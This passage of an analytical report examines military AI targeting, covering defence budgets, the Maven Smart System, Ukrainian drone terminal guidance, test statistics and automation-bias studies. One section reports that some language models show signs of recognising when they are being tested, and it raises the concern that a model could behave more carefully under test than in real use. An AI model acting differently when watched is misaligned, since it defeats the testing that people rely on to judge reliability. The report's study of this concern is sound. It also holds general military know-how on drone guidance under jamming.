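| Russia | $190 billion (estimate) | +5.9% | War in Ukraine; more drones and other cheap weapons in large numbers |
| Germany | $114 billion | +24% | The government can now borrow for most military spending |
| India | $92.1 billion | +8.9% | Aircraft and air force operations after the conflict with Pakistan in May 2025 |
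| United Kingdom | $89.0 billion | −2.0% | Below the government's target of 2.5% of GDP by 2027 |
| Ukraine | $84.1 billion (estimate) | +20% | Ammunition, arms production and personnel; 40% of GDP |
| France | $68.0 billion | +1.5% | $21.1 billion for equipment, up 11% |
| Israel | $48.3 billion | −4.9% | Less intense fighting in Gaza, but spending still 97% above 2022 |
| South Korea | $47.8 billion | +2.6% | Missile defence, pre-emptive strike and retaliation |
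| Turkey | $30.0 billion | +7.2% | 22% of spending goes to a fund for the domestic arms industry |

Multiplying each total by the 1.9 per cent that CSET found for China would give a meaningless result, because nothing suggests that these countries give AI the same share. Ukraine and Russia are fighting a war with drones, while Germany is rebuilding an entire army.

Russia's spending is the hardest to assess, with about 79 per cent of its national defence budget classified in 2025, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. SIPRI reports that Russia's use of drones has expanded rapidly, partly to make up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles. A budget like this might not show the drones at all, and it would not show which of them can recognise targets. Some states also pay for weapons with money from outside the official military budget. Iran funds parts of its drone and missile programmes this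 way, often with oil revenue.

Foreign partners gave or lent Ukraine $52.2 billion to support its state budget in 2025, so the $84.1 billion it spent is a weak guide to what it could afford alone. SIPRI's estimate of military aid to Ukraine also leaves out the value of weapons that other states donated from their stocks.

Military spending is easier to study in open societies, but their accounts are becoming less clear. NATO's 32 members spent $1,581 billion in 2025, including $559 billion by its European members. In June 2025 the alliance agreed to raise its spending target to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. Up to 1.5 percentage points of this can go to loosely defined related spending, such as protecting infrastructure or strengthening the arms industry. SIPRI warns that governments could relabel civilian projects to meet the target, and mentions Italy's reported attempt to include a bridge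 to Sicily. A data centre that serves both a civilian ministry and an army would be even easier to include.

Adding joint programmes to national budgets also risks counting some money twice. NATO runs an accelerator for start-ups called DIANA, and the European Union has its own defence funds, but member states ultimately provide most of the money for both.

Market-research firms sell single world totals for "military AI", usually with a forecast, which these public sources lack. The totals can differ widely because each firm decides what to include. One might count the full price of a drone with object-recognition software, while another counts only the software. Under a narrow definition of AI, less than 2 per cent of the Pentagon's 2026 request for AI and autonomy would count. A total based on company sales can also count a camera twice, once when a supplier sells it to a drone maker and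 again when the army buys the drone. For China and Russia, the firms face the same secrecy as everyone else. Their totals are therefore useless for comparing states or judging how fast any of them is spending.

### Does spending follow rivals' spending?

There is good evidence that states react to one another's overall military spending. SIPRI links Japan's 9.7 per cent rise in 2025 to concern about China and North Korea, and Taiwan's 14 per cent rise to larger and more complex Chinese exercises around the island. Morocco and Algeria both spend more because of their dispute over Western Sahara. India and Pakistan both increased their budgets after fighting each other in May 2025.

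But these are mostly reactions to threats and wars rather than to a rival's budget as such. Allies also influence spending. European governments feared Russia but were also unsure whether the United States would defend them, and Taiwan promised to spend more after pressure from President Trump.

China fits the idea of a spending race less neatly. Its military budget has grown for 31 years in a row, whether American spending rose or fell. In 2025 it was 1.7 per cent of GDP, the same as the average since 2016, so it has grown roughly in line with the economy. But a steady share of GDP can hide a change in how the money is used. Equipment took about a third of the official budget in the mid-2000s and 42.4 per cent in 2024. CSIS dates China's serious military modernisation from the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, which showed that the PLA was poorly equipped to deter foreign intervention.

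No comparable test is possible for AI. Testing whether Chinese spending follows American spending, or the reverse, would require figures for both countries over many years, all using the same definition. For China, there is only one extrapolation from 2020 and one comparison between parts of 2023 and 2024. The Pentagon's budget had no separate line for AI and autonomy until fiscal 2026.

The purchases themselves are more informative than the spending totals. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA concentrated on countering American strengths and repeatedly requested software to detect submarines and deal with satellites. This shows that Chinese officers have the United States in mind when they decide what to buy, though they might have wanted to spend as much even without an American AI programme to worry about.

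Officials in Washington appear to watch China in the same way. Sam Bresnick, one of the CSET researchers, told The Star's *The AI race* (2026) that members of the Trump administration see China's progress and conclude that the military must adopt commercial technology to stay competitive. Bresnick is inferring their motives from outside the administration, but his account fits the president's public statements.

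In early December 2026, Trump urged Congress to approve $1.5 trillion for defence. The Asian Age's *Need $1.5 Trillion Military Budget to Match China* (2026) presented the request as an effort to keep up with Beijing. In a social media post quoted by ChinaTechNews, Trump wrote that China was spending "over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies" on its military. That is almost twelve times SIPRI's estimate for China and more than its total for the whole world. He did not say which subsidies he meant, and no plausible published estimate comes close to his figure.

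Days later, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, Trump said he wanted the increase "because China and other countries are building like ...", and that the competition extended to advanced AI (IANS, *Trump cites China in $1.5 trillion defence push*, 2026). He gave no breakdown of how he would spend the money.

More careful analysts can also treat uncertain evidence as a reason to spend. Probasco and colleagues list small Chinese prototypes but acknowledge that they cannot tell how well the PLA's systems work or how widely it has adopted them. They still recommend that the United States invest in hiding its forces from Chinese sensors and reform its purchasing so that it can experiment faster. Planners cannot always wait for proof, and the study also calls for talks with China on the responsible use of decision-support systems.

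Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, wrote in 2022 that "threat inflation" is a major problem in assessments of China's military. Jackie Deal, who founded the Long Term Strategy Group, rejects that criticism of her firm's estimate and argues that China has spent two decades arming as if war could come at any time. They disagree about China's forces as a whole, which include ships and aircraft that analysts can count. Software for choosing targets leaves much less to count, so either side is more likely to be wrong about it.

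## What military problems is targeting automation meant to solve?

Some reasons for armed forces to automate parts of targeting have little to do with another state's AI. For example, they collect more video than they can watch, and enemy launchers drive away before anyone approves a strike. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that governments pursue defence AI as often to make up for shortages of time, money and manpower as to reach the technological frontier. If a state would have bought the software anyway, rivalry explains less of its spending. Many of these problems need only software that sorts data, while a few require a machine to choose what to hit.

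### More footage than analysts can watch

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone looking at the footage, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* No precise public figures exist for the backlog, so CSIS offers a commercial comparison. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts, although most of the images presumably show nothing of military interest.

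The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 under Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel. Its software processes images and video from drones and flags possible threats (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner.

Rivalry was one of the project's motives from the start. Its founding memo called for AI to "maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors" (quoted in Probasco 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). But the unwatched footage came from wars against insurgents who had no comparable AI, so the Pentagon would have had this problem even without a rival. AI can solve it just by sorting the footage, without choosing what to attack.

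### How Maven takes a target from sensor to weapon

Maven became a targeting system because Cukor wanted to connect intelligence work more closely with operations. He partnered with the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice. The corps developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began with simulations and moved on to live fire at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles tied to the exercises, and at least 21 companies contributed.

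At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. These can include drone video, satellite radar images, intercepted signals and written documents. Image-recognition models search the pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The operator sees the results on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilian populations.

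When the operator selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, operators use a part of the program called the Target Workbench to approve or reject targets, put them in order and send commands directly to weapons systems. They can then watch the strike through the same sensor feeds and store their assessment of the damage.

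Language models were added later, and analysts can question them in ordinary English. A former Maven technology chief said the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first language model to do this work in Maven.

The number of Maven users has grown quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported 20,000 active users in May 2025. A Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO is also introducing it across the alliance (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

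Fewer people may rely on the software than user counts suggest. Central Command had about 13,000 Maven accounts in 2024, but only about 2,500 people used theirs regularly, an admiral there said at a conference (Breaking Defense, 2024). The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network combined for fiscal 2027.

### How much time and staff does Maven save?

According to the best-known figure, from Probasco's study for CSET, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American military history.

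The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Many of the interviewees had helped to build the system. Probasco does not give the number of targets, the time per target or the error rate for either cell, and the corps was shooting at practice targets while the Iraq cell was working in a war. The study is good evidence that Maven saves a lot of labour, but the ratio of 100 to one is much less certain.

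The main public figure for time saved comes from Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the intelligence agency responsible for Maven's image analysis. He told a conference in 2025 that one targeting cell had cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it "from hours to minutes" in a recent exercise. This figure covers only one cell, and Whitworth's agency has a stake in the program. An unnamed official of the same agency credited image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. CSIS takes this estimate from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and does not say how it was calculated.

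The Army wants units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike it. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

### Targets that move before approval

In 2024 Ukrainian forces launched a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Shield AI, from about 40 kilometres behind the front. It flew another 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a battery of Buk anti-aircraft missiles. The drone relayed the coordinates, and a HIMARS rocket launcher fired on the battery, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Buk launchers are mobile, so the coordinates would soon have been useless if they had passed slowly between headquarters.

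The value of shortening a kill chain depends on how people were using the time saved, though Brigadier General John Cogbill of Central Command told an interviewer that "shortening kill chains is universally good". Spending an hour copying coordinates between computers does not in itself protect anyone, but a second drone passing over during that hour may show that the targeted launcher is now parked beside a school.

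A launcher can drive away before it is hit, whether or not its owner has AI. An opponent's automation can make this problem worse, because an artillery crew that expects return fire within three minutes has to find its own targets sooner. Even then, sharing data faster may speed up targeting enough. Letting software approve strikes would help only if human approval caused most of the delay, and the published figures do not separate approval time from the time taken by other steps.

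### Jamming and the final approach

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by live video, usually over a radio link. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot can lose contact with the drone just before it reaches its target. Hills and buildings also cut the link. Even without jamming, the signal can arrive two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

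Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the flight without the pilot. CSIS describes a widely used Ukrainian system, the VGI-9, in which the pilot enters a code before the mission to activate the targeting function, then flies the drone to the area by video. If jamming begins on the way, a cruise mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

The pilot then finds a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. After that, the onboard computer steers the drone towards the selected point, even if the radio link fails. While the link works, the pilot can still make small corrections, for example to aim at thinner armour.

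A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100 and contains a camera and a small computer. One algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the target's outline as it moves. The module needs to follow only one object for a short time, so it can run on a cheap chip. This limited tracking also means the drone may hit a tank away from the aim point. Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of that point, which may disable the tank without destroying it.

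### Do guided drones hit more often?

CSIS puts the success rate of drone strikes at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. The figures come from interviews, and people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. CSIS cites no trial that counted launches and hits. It describes the improvement as threefold to fourfold, but a rise from 10 to 70 per cent would be sevenfold.

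Frontline operators told CSIS that FPV drone missions typically succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Kirichenko (2025), in an article for the US Army War College, puts the success rate at 30 to 50 per cent without AI and around 80 per cent with it. AI may therefore roughly double a skilled pilot's success rate.

The results can also depend on which flights are counted. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who said crews struggled to get guided quadcopters within range of a target. A hit rate that included only drones that had locked on would leave out these failures. The same manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Other companies told CSIS that their software could lock on from a kilometre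 or more.

Stepanenko, writing for the Institute for the Study of War, found in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. In footage from early 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In 2024, Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate from the CSIS study that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of its 2025 purchases.

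Later accounts are more favourable. Trench Art, a military newsletter, describes terminal guidance as widespread in Ukraine and effective under jamming. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, found that Russian jamming had failed to keep up with Ukraine's drones by mid-2026. Neither gives a new measured hit rate, but together they suggest the doubts of 2025 are out of date.

Both armies also counter jamming without AI, by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands without any radio signal. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones rose from about a fifth to 70 per cent of those in use in Ukraine's National Guard. The cable limits the drone's range, but the pilot stays in control until impact.

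Jamming would be a problem even if the enemy had no AI, and solving it does not always require AI. In terminal guidance, the pilot has already chosen the target, so the software does not have to. The pressure to automate that choice is stronger on long flights, where the drone may lose its link before anyone has seen a target. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described Russian forces testing swarms of up to six drones in May 2025. According to Stepanenko, these drones reportedly detect, classify and select targets and need no operator to authorise the strike.

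### Too few soldiers

A single first-person-view (FPV) drone strike can occupy three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The team needs a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosives and a commander to approve the attack. This is a serious burden for Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia. Ukrainian officers and officials told CSIS that their central aim was to replace people in direct combat with unmanned systems.

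In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns. People operated all of them remotely, so the attack kept soldiers away from the fighting without automating any decision to shoot.

Terminal guidance also saves labour, because new operators can learn to use it in less than a day and need fewer attempts to hit a target. A crew whose success rate rises from 15 to 75 per cent can do the work that previously took five crews, and its commander can still approve every attack.

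Ukraine's shortage of personnel comes from fighting a larger country and would exist even if Russia had no AI. Software that sorts data and guides drones can relieve much of it. But shrinking the crew would require one person to oversee many drones at once. At some point that person could no longer examine each target, and the software would be making part of the choice of targets.

### Cheap drones and fast missiles

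Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, an average of 171 a day, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. A defender who fires an expensive interceptor missile at each drone may run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones.

Ukraine defends against air attacks partly with cheap interceptor drones that crash into their targets or explode next to them. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) credits interceptors with nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills and reports success rates of up to 95 per cent with AI assistance. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, and the 95 per cent figure is the best result, not an average. Defence ministry rules still require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception.

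The number of attacking drones is enough to make defenders want faster software, even when the drones do not use AI. A basic Shahed can fly to coordinates that its crew entered before launch. Some newer Russian drones also have onboard target recognition, according to a Ukrainian specialist quoted by The Strategist, an Australian security site, which gives defenders another reason to want faster software.

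Soldiers have even less time to react when a small drone dives at their trench. The Fourth Law plans to place sentry drones in front of trenches. They would watch the sky, take off by themselves when an enemy drone approached, and ram it or explode nearby. The software would have to choose the target, because the attack might be over by the time a soldier had checked a screen.

The case for automating targeting is strongest for defence against fast missiles. A missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second. If a ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometres away, the crew have about 25 seconds to identify it, decide what to do and destroy it. Ships therefore carry rapid-fire guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically while someone supervises.

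This hardly depends on AI, let alone on a rival in AI. A missile heading for a ship stands out by its speed and course, so fixed rules can identify it without a model trained on images. Few civilian objects move that way, and the crew decide when to switch the gun to automatic. The success of these guns is therefore not evidence that software can safely choose among vehicles on a busy road.

### Can automation spare civilians?

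The humanitarian case for targeting automation rests mainly on accuracy. Software does not get tired or frightened, and it can give analysts more time to check targets before an attack. Cukor recalled that before Maven, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. A drone that reaches its target also does not crash elsewhere with its explosives on board. According to CSIS, Ukrainian units often need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine unguided ones. An army would want these benefits even without a rival, and none of them requires software to choose the target.

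The evidence that automated targeting reduces civilian casualties is much weaker. The Ukrainian hit rates measure whether a drone struck what its pilot had marked, not whether the pilot had marked a lawful target. Recognition software could help with that judgment. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, but its listed target types include those civilian vehicles, so it could be used to hit them as well as to avoid them.

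CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but cites no error rates. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven has changed since then. Soldiers in the corps switched off algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy, which suggests that experienced users can catch some errors.

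Greater accuracy can also coincide with more civilian deaths if it makes strikes easier to carry out. Suppose 4 per cent of an army's strikes hit the wrong target, and new software halves that to 2 per cent. If the army then carries out 1,000 strikes in the time it used to need for 100, the number of wrong strikes rises from 4 to 20. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the pace of strikes on the first day of the war with Iran.

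## What does it take to verify a targeting system?

The number of wrong strikes a faster system produces depends on its error rate, which an armed force can learn only by testing. Testers have to state what the system must do, test its recognition model on unfamiliar images, and then test the complete system in realistic conditions. They also need to test it with its operators and against an enemy who tries to deceive it, and to keep measuring its error rate after units start using it.

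### Requirements and test images

A requirement that software "finds rocket launchers" is too vague to test. A usable one might be that the software flags at least 95 per cent of listed types of launcher in drone video, by day and by night, and no more than 2 per cent of other objects. The requirement would also list untested conditions, such as snow. It sets two percentages because a missed launcher can fire again and a false alarm can lead to an attack on a farmer's lorry.

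Testers then run the model on held-out data, which are images the developers didn't use to train it. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so if some frames from a flight go into training and others into the test, a model can score well by memorizing. Images from other places and dates are a harder and fairer test. Even a good test set loses its value if developers check every new version against it and keep whichever scores best.

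Tuning a model for one region can cause a similar problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics or East Asia. Repeatedly adjusting it to the test region can make it worse elsewhere, even on terrain it was trained on.

The share of real targets among the test images also affects how good a detector looks. Suppose a detector that exactly meets the requirement above searches an area with 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers.

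| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

About two thirds of the detector's alerts (198 of 293) are wrong because other objects outnumber launchers by 99 to one. The detector flags 95 of the 100 launchers, but it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 other objects. It still classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98 per cent.

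On a test set with equal numbers of launchers and other objects, about 98 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be right. If the area held only 10 launchers, about 95 per cent would be wrong. To make nine in ten alerts right in the original example, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

The detector could still be very useful to an analyst, who would find nearly all the launchers by examining 293 objects instead of 10,000. But it would be disastrous in a weapon that attacked everything the detector flagged.

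### How many trials are enough?

A recognition model is only one part of a targeting system. The radio link may degrade the video, or an error in the drone's position may put a correctly identified truck on the wrong side of a road. If an attack depends on five independent steps that each work 99 per cent of the time, all five work only about 95 per cent of the time. Trials therefore need to cover the whole system, from sensor to weapon, in rain, dust and jamming.

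Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and a series of trials produces no failures at all. If *p* is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 per cent. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, which is better than the required 1 in 1,000, still has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

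The trials must be independent for this to work. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but if they all show one truck from one angle, they count as little more than one trial. The bound also applies only to the conditions the trials covered, so 3,000 successes in summer forests are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a city in winter.

An army running 20 live trials a day would need 150 days to complete a series of 3,000. Simulation is far quicker, but if the simulator doesn't model the glare that blinds the real camera, none of its runs will reveal that failure.

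### Opponents who look for weaknesses

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that the system will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in the trials. An enemy will try to change that mix. If strips of tape on a launcher's roof make the model label it a bus, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in ordinary trials is a poor guide to the failure rate in use, because crews who learn the trick will tape every roof. They might also find out which civilian lorries the software mistakes for launchers and use them as decoys.

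Testers need people who play the enemy and have the time and freedom to search for such tricks. Their results are hard to express as a failure rate. They can report how much time and what resources they needed to fool the system, but a real opponent may be more patient or have a captured copy of the software.

### Do operators catch the errors?

The important error rate for a decision-support system is that of the software and its human reviewers working together. Automation bias could make this rate much higher than testers expect. Experiments on automation bias have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure different things.

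The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

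In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

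However, changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, and participants got only about half of the practice rounds right on their own, hardly better than guessing. The study is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about who relies on it too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to measuring automation bias. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

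Across all trials, including those in which the AI was right, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. West Point's training may explain the gap, but the study cannot show this, since the cadets volunteered and took the test three years after the public did.

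The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. The AI was right in roughly half of the trials, so the figure would mean that cadets rejected almost nine tenths of its correct advice. The researchers counted advice as followed only when someone changed an answer, so they seem to have treated people who kept an already correct answer as rejecting the advice.

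The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a teammate described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. This is a good habit if the description is true, but if an army calls a system "tested" after a few hurried trials, its best-trained officers may be the ones who trust it too readily.

People did much worse when they could not check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 participants a rapid series of images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

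When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. They never learned whether they had been right. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to reproduce military procedure, but an officer with thirty seconds and one old image may face much the same uncertainty.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study highlighted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. Participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it deserves trust. This reluctance was strongest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

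Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

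One of those limits is that comparing approval rates doesn't show how often officers catch the software's mistakes. Officers who approved 90 per cent of human proposals and 80 per cent of the software's would be averse to the software, yet they might still approve most of its mistakes.

Other studies rely on what people say about their own trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking them to rate their trust in invented military AI systems whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned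 following it blindly, but people who defer to a machine may not notice it.

None of these experiments reproduced a long shift with hundreds of alerts, most of them routine. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a detector could therefore make operators less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. Operators can also cause deaths by rejecting a system's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

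In the launcher example, the number of errors that reach approval depends heavily on the reviewers. If they accepted wrong alerts at the cadets' estimated rate, they would approve about 16 of the 198 false alarms. At the public's rate, they would approve about 36. These numbers shouldn't be used to predict errors in a real headquarters, where the task is different. A proper test would plant known false targets among the alerts during a full shift and count how many the reviewers approved.

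### Why the evidence goes out of date

A targeting system may change before an army has finished testing it. At 20 trials a day, for example, 3,000 trials would take 150 days, while Maven's development cycles lasted 90. Retraining a neural network to fix one fault can also change its output for unrelated images, so trial results for the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

After every update, testers can rerun the held-out images overnight, which will catch many new faults, but they cannot repeat months of live trials with operators and a mock enemy. Someone has to judge which changes are large enough to need new trials. Directive 3000.09 requires review after substantial updates, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it does not define "substantial". The directive also does not specify how often testers should re-examine a model that keeps learning.

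A new camera, the first snow or an enemy's switch to a different truck can also lower a model's accuracy, even if nobody has changed the software.

Language models are even harder to test. A launcher detector takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, so testers can at least describe the inputs and the correct outputs. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, describes military software that uses general-purpose models to turn large volumes of data into recommendations for commanders. These models accept almost any text. A staff officer might ask one to rank forty targets, then paste in a weather report and a badly translated intercept and ask again. No test set can cover every request, and two experts may disagree about which ranking is right.

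Some of these models also show signs of recognising a test. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model could often tell when it was being tested, according to Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did.

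These findings do not concern targeting, and a model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave differently outside one. But if it is more careful during tests, even 3,000 trials without a failure could overstate its reliability in war. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Testers can make trials look more like ordinary work, for example by replaying real requests from a headquarters, but they cannot be sure that the model treats the trials as it would treat real work.

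### Can an army test a system by using it?

Supporters of early fielding can reply that no test range reproduces a real front, and that waiting can do harm. Soldiers without the new software still have to find launchers, and an analyst ten hours into a shift misses some too. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the people and tools it would replace, holding it back until testers have proved it nearly perfect could lead to more deaths.

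Using a targeting system in the field is a good way to find its faults when soldiers see failures quickly, the failures do little harm, and the developers hear about them. Terminal guidance on a cheap drone often meets these conditions. If another drone films the attack, the crew know within minutes whether the weapon hit the vehicle they marked. A miss over an empty field loses little more than the drone, and the manufacturer can send out a correction soon afterwards. Interceptors that ram other drones are a similar case when they operate away from towns.

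Software that proposes buildings or people as targets is much harder to verify. After a strike, an overhead image shows a destroyed house whether or not the intended person was inside. Unless someone investigates, the unit may record a success, and developers may use that record to train the next version. Targets the software failed to propose leave even less evidence. The operators could keep making the same mistake without finding out, like the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment.

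Fielding a system does not reduce the number of trials needed to verify it. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would still take about 3,000 uses without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 100, 3,000 uses in a war would include about 30 failures, each of which could be an attack on the wrong target.

Armed forces can get some of the benefits of real use without these risks if they run new software alongside the existing targeting process but do not act on its output. They can then compare its proposals with what analysts decide and later discover. This exposes the system to real weather, real sensors and an enemy who is trying to hide. It cannot show how reviewers will behave once they depend on the software, so the next step would be limited use, perhaps for sorting footage in one area, before the software proposes any strikes.

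At every step, the unit needs to record whether each proposal turned out to be correct. Commanders should also decide in advance how many errors would make them stop. Soldiers can switch off a failing algorithm, as some did with Maven, only if they can still do the work without it. If an army has already reassigned the analysts the software replaced, commanders may have to keep using a system they know is failing.

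## How could rivalry push a state to field a system too early?

Running 3,000 live trials could delay an army's new system by five months. That delay is harder to accept when an enemy is about to field something similar.

Rivalry could lower testing standards if an army believes that a targeting system gives its owner an advantage and that a rival will soon have one. The army cannot see whether the rival is testing properly. If the rival skips its tests and war comes, the careful army may have to fight a faster opponent with its old methods. To avoid this, it may field its own system early and accept more failures than it otherwise would. If the rival finds out, it may reason the same way and cut its own tests. Both armies would then have unreliable systems, and neither would have a lead.

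Any of these steps can fail. The system might make little difference in battle, or skipping the tests might save too little time to matter. An army might also fear its own unreliable software more than the enemy's.

### A game between two armies

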